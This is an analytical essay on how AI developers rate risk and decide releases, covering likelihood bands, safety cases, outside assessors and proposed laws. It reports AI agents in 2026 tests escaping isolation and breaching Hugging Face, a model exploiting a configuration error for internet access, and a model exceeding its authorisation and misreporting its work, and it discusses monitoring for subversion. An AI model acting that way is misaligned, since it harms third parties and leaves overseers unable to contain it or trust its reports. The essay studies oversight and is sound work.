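The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress in AI capabilities.

The two findings are compatible, because a model can improve faster than experts expect on written tests and still help a novice in a laboratory less than they expect. Hong and colleagues point out that LLMs do very well on biology benchmarks, yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. A developer might therefore need to raise expert forecasts of what the next model can do and lower forecasts of how much that will help a novice, rather than raise or lower all of them. One trial is too little evidence for choosing the size of either correction.

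### Whether bands hide the uncertainty

A rating of L2 means that the chance is between 0.1% and 1%, whether the analyst knows it to within a tenth or only to within a factor of 100. Supporters of bands can argue that this range is an honest statement of the analyst's uncertainty, but that is true only if the uncertainty happens to match the width of the band.

In the biological example, the central estimate of 0.045% a year is in L1. If the attack would cause $50 billion in damage, the risk is L1/S5, which scores 5 and passes easily. But the range extends to 0.7%, which is in L2, where a loss of that size scores 10 and is a no-go. A box like those Duijm suggests would show this possibility, which can't be seen when the risk is plotted in a single cell.

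The same range would be precise enough for an attack that causes $2 billion in damage. The whole range is below the 1% limit for S4, so the risk passes even though the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 15 in either direction.

The experiments on wording suggest that people pay attention to the width of a range. When Budescu and colleagues showed readers narrower numerical ranges, the readers' own ranges for "very unlikely" shrank from 20 percentage points to 12. Budescu and colleagues recommend making a range as precise as the evidence behind it. In Budescu's advice to an IPCC meeting (2016), for example, "likely" might mean 60% to 85% by default but 65% to 75% where the data justify it. An AI developer would more often need to widen the range than narrow it.

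Sutherland and colleagues accept that numbers on a grid can make a rough assessment look more precise than it is. They consider vague words a greater danger, because intelligence analysts have interpreted "serious possibility" as anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. They didn't test ways of showing uncertainty on a grid, but they list the question for future research.

### Evidence that would settle the question

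Developers could check their likelihood ratings for common harms by counting how many of those harms happen. If a developer gives 100 separate risks a yearly chance of 1% to 10% each, an average of one to ten of them should happen per year. Frauds and small security breaches are frequent enough for this check.

Catastrophes are too rare for developers to check their likelihood estimates against outcomes. To be 95% confident that the average chance of a group of risks is below 1% a year, a developer would need to see no events among about 300 independent risks in a year. To show that the average is below 0.1%, it would need to see none among about 3,000. Accurate forecasts of more common harms, such as fraud, would be some evidence that a team can judge likelihoods, but the same team could still be bad at forecasting pandemics.

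A developer could find out much sooner whether its ratings are repeatable by giving the same test results and background information to a dozen separate teams and comparing the likelihood rows they choose. Ball and Watt did something similar with students, and the same design would work with people who assess AI models. If most teams chose the same row or adjacent ones, likelihood bands would be reliable enough for a first ranking. If their ratings were spread over three or four rows, the developer would have good reason to rely on capability thresholds instead. Agreement wouldn't prove that the teams were right, since they could all share a mistaken assumption.

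Larger trials would give a better estimate of how much models help. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds from a success rate of 6.6%. That is nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Developers would also have to repeat such trials as new models appear. Newer models were already out when Hong and colleagues published their results, about six months after their trial ended. To estimate the number of attempts, developers could compare the number of accounts they ban for serious misuse with what governments know about people trying to build such weapons.

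## Should a rating bind the release decision, and who should decide?

Even with better risk estimates, somebody would still have to decide what happens when a model exceeds the limit. In the example grid, a score of 10 or more stops the release automatically. A company could instead treat the score as one piece of evidence and let its managers decide, or leave the decision to a regulator. The same choice arises with capability tiers and numerical limits.

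### The case for a fixed rule

The main reason to make a rating binding is commercial pressure. A developer earns the revenue from a release, but other people suffer most of the harm if it goes wrong. Suppose each week of delay costs a company $50 million, and lawsuits would make it pay for a tenth of any damage it causes. Risk A has an expected loss of $81 million a year, so the company's share is about $8 million, little more than it loses from one day of delay. Managers who consider only the company's finances would release the model. If the company had promised to stay below a published limit, those managers would have to break that promise openly to release a model that exceeded it.

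The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* is an early guide to making such promises. Under its approach, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if the safeguards aren't in place. METR lists a commitment to halt development in similar circumstances among the common elements of companies' safety policies.

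But a company can also withdraw its promise. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this exception is that a company that pauses alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. However, it applies when competition is close, which is also when managers have the strongest reason to cut corners. It could apply most of the time. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

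Anthropic did delay the start of training for its next model that month, by at least six weeks, to improve security. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay, according to Amodei, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory by January. The company's shares rose more than 8% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't obviously punish the delay, although many other things affect a share price. Still, a voluntary delay gives no assurance about later models, when waiting may cost more.

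### The case for judgement

If a rating binds the release decision, any error in the rating carries over into the decision. For example, the rule could pass the larger of two risks and stop the smaller one. Managers who are free to reconsider the rating can correct such errors.

Managers can also respond to evidence that nobody expected when the company wrote the rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long-running tasks. When staff began using it on a limited basis, they saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations. Under a rule based only on the old tests, staff could have kept using the model.

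Managers can use judgement to excuse a risk as well as to catch one. A company could prevent them from excusing risks by always blocking a release rated above the limit, while still letting managers refuse one rated below it. In the example grid, managers could then stop A but could not release B by arguing that its rating was unfair.

Such a rule would also block some models that are safe enough. An AI developer could allow waivers, as NASA does in its hardware reviews, and publish each one with the reasons for it. If it granted waivers often, though, the decision would again depend mostly on judgement.

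### Who decides inside the companies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

This arrangement separates advice from approval. The advisers can recommend a safeguard that delays release without having to justify the delay to customers. But the leaders who can reject the advice are responsible for the company's commercial success. A board committee that intervenes must overrule the executives it normally relies on for information.

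Other developers published similar arrangements in 2025. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision and informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, if a model had reached a critical capability level, a corporate governance body had to approve the safety argument before general release. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The companies differed in who prepared the evidence and who was told about the decision, but all kept final approval inside the company.

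### Three release decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first AI company to take this approach with a new model. Limiting access makes harm less likely because far fewer criminals can use the model, but it doesn't make the model less capable. In a risk matrix, the risk could move down one or more rows. In a system of capability tiers, the model would stay in the same tier, and the company would count the limited access as a safeguard.

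OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a published tier changing what a company did. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity on 7 August, it said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Eleven days later, many Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold because they did not yet meet stricter security standards. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new environments. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, not only training and evaluation.

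In September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the highest tier, and released the model the same month with limits on its cyber abilities. The rating determined which conditions the company had to meet, and OpenAI's own leaders decided whether it had met them. Unlike a score of 12 in the example grid, a Critical rating did not rule out release.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to the user. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain also describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" (giving up when a task becomes difficult). GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models. Associated Press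 (2026) likewise reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

No published tier clearly required this decision. None of the Preparedness Framework's three categories covers how well a model respects its instructions. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers come closer, but they are mostly exploratory and concern a model's autonomy and ability to evade monitoring. A stricter reading might have required it, because before OpenAI releases a High or Critical model, it must show that a misaligned version would not cause severe harm by itself. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, a tendency to exceed its authority could have undermined that argument. Jain's statement did not mention this requirement, so the decision looks more like a judgement based on an internal standard.

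This is good evidence that judgement can stop a release that the published rules might have allowed. It is weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but he noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the available information did not show how likely it was to cause harm. GPT-6.2 Astra had followed by 20 November. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports better protection against people who try to extract the model's private reasoning, which is a different problem from a model exceeding its scope. Unless OpenAI publishes the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, outsiders can't check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it.

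### Harm before the release gate

A release gate does not protect against harm that a model causes during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that act by themselves using tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved.

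A low residual risk at release would have been irrelevant here, because it depends on safeguards that testers deliberately weaken. The company needed an earlier gate to decide whether the test itself was safe to run. OpenAI's post of 18 November also covers this period. It divides a model's life into three stages, and emphasises containment during research; alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment; and protection against both misuse and misalignment during external deployment.

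OpenAI has introduced some binding rules inside its research systems. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system for stopping research work. Every task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, and a refusal takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the software blocks all requests. The system already applies to research on frontier models.

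When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

These rules put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Employees can probably follow them more easily than a similar rule about releases, because pausing one experiment for a few hours disrupts little, while holding back a flagship model can cost months of revenue. A company can therefore accept many false alarms in its laboratory that would be very expensive at the release gate.

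Larger pauses still depend on judgement, as when OpenAI both set the condition for resuming training and decided when it had met it. In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Insider reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

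### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims that people can check. At a gate that uses safety cases, reviewers examine this argument instead of only looking up a score.

For the hospital attack, the main claim might be that the chance of a $2 billion loss is below 1% a year. The developer could support this with three smaller claims: no more than 50 criminal groups a year will seriously attempt the attack, access checks will stop at least 40 of them, and each of the other ten will have at most a 0.1% chance of success. Together, these claims imply a yearly chance just under 1%. The evidence might include police intelligence, records of rejected accounts, and tests in which experts try to get past the filter.

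Reviewers can then challenge any step. If they think the access checks will stop only 25 groups, their estimate of the chance rises to about 2.5% and the main claim fails. A risk matrix would show them only that the risk had moved from L2 to L3, not which assumption caused the change. A safety case must also define "safe enough", so the company still needs a limit.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that the safety documents for a reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions) should cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI calls these initial guidelines and is working on a framework to codify them. The investigations matter because an incident can disprove a safety claim. After the breach of Hugging Face, for example, a safety case could no longer rely on the same isolation controls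 without explaining why they had failed and what had changed.

Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations that OpenAI invited to examine its safety work in November, is checking claims of this kind. As the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, there are four:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong evaluations and adversarial testing do not bring out subversion.
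- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a lack of observed attempts means little unless OpenAI would have noticed them. If its monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, they would miss a single attempt half the time and miss all of five attempts about 3% of the time. Detecting no attempts would then be fairly good evidence against frequent subversion but poor evidence against a rare, well-chosen attempt.

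Safety cases can also easily be one-sided, because the developer chooses the claims and most of the evidence, and its staff want the model to pass. It matters who reviews the case, since a long document with many references may persuade reviewers even if it omits the most important way the model could fail.

### Independent assessors

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), Berkeley researchers Newman, Raman and colleagues argue that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. Food and drug manufacturers do not have the final say on the safety of their own products, and the researchers see little justification for treating AI differently. They cite Google, which disclosed in March 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the critical level within months. They welcome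 the disclosure but object that Google alone decided where to put the threshold, whether a model had crossed it, and what to do next.

Newman and colleagues want governments, universities and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check the results. An independent tester who applies a company's own threshold can confirm that a model is below it but can't say whether the threshold is too high. They also doubt the independence of industry-wide bodies that get almost all their money from leading developers.

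Some people who praised OpenAI for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra still wanted outside oversight. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to test these allegations.

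OpenAI took a step towards outside scrutiny the same month. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will work inside the company, and ITPro describes their tasks:

| Assessor | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Examines whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it |
| **Goodfire** | Analyses models during training runs to find faults and check alignment |
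| **METR** | Carries out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| **Transluce** | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |

Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

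thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that it falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. She says that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

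The value of a second review depends largely on whether outside reviewers have enough access to run their own tests. Suppose the company's review and the outside review each miss one dangerous model in five. If their errors are independent, a dangerous model passes both reviews only 4% of the time. If the outsiders rely on the company's tests and miss the same problems, the figure stays close to 20%. A second review also stops more safe models. If each review wrongly rejects one safe model in ten, and these errors are independent, 19% of safe models will fail at least one review.

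The assessors' job is to investigate and report, so OpenAI still makes the release decision. The company says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September. The accord is voluntary, and Amodei argues that a single company breaking its commitments could endanger the public. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he welcomed the accord but wants Congress to turn such commitments into law.

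### Government power to block a model

A government with the power to refuse a release could enforce a limit even when the developer disagreed. In October 2026 the news site Politico obtained a confidential draft of a US bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to a blog's summary of Politico's report, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

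The bill therefore has a limit for severity but apparently none for likelihood. The hospital attack and risks A and B would all cause more than $1 billion in damage, but it's much less clear whether an attack with a 0.9% chance a year counts as "imminent". If officials thought it did, they could block almost any powerful model. If they wanted proof that somebody was planning an attack, they could hardly ever act. A numerical limit would make the rule less open to dispute, but people would then argue about the estimated likelihood.

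Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, independent evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce and have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would prevent the most direct conflict of interest, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract would still have a reason not to be too strict. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

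On 30 November Amodei published a broader proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants legislation based on five principles:

| Principle | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | Companies assess advanced models before training them or using them internally, as well as before release |
| **Testing and auditing** | Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block unsafe ones |
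| **Embedded evaluators** | Independent evaluators get access similar to that of employees |
| **Speed limit on self-improvement** | A company waits 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps to build a more capable one |
| **Pacing the frontier** | Companies may not train or deploy models beyond set capability levels unless their safeguards improve to match |

The first and last principles would move the gate earlier, to training, where the Hugging Face breach showed one was needed. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for the harm they caused, as InfoCom explains. That liability would give them a reason to do more than the law required, although the example of risk A suggests the reason may be weak if they pay for only a small part of the damage.

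The waiting period is unusual because it would bind companies without any rating. A company couldn't shorten it by dividing a risk into smaller ones or lowering an estimate. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). But a fixed delay applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, and 90 days of study will help only if researchers use the time well and know what to look for. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's own trial lasts just 14 days and exempts safety work, and that a qualified agency could extend the legal period.

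OpenAI published its proposal for shared thresholds a few hours after Amodei's. The proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. The criteria for passing the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

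According to InfoCom, the proposal would make safeguards a condition of progress but leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Perplexity, the proposal's preferred measure, could also be hard for an outside body to use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

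*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the whole plan depends on officials whose motives Amodei hardly examines, and that the rules would help the leading developers keep competitors out. Outside approval removes the developer's conflict of interest, but officials have their own interests. They may refuse too many models because the public will blame them for a disaster but not for a delayed medical discovery, or approve too many because the president wants to stay ahead of China. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, would leave AI companies to manage the safety risks themselves, according to CBS News.

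Other critics think Amodei's plan is too permissive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Under such a ban, a low risk rating would not allow a manager or official to approve a prohibited system. Somebody would still have to decide which systems were too powerful to control, and would need a capability threshold and reliable tests to do so.
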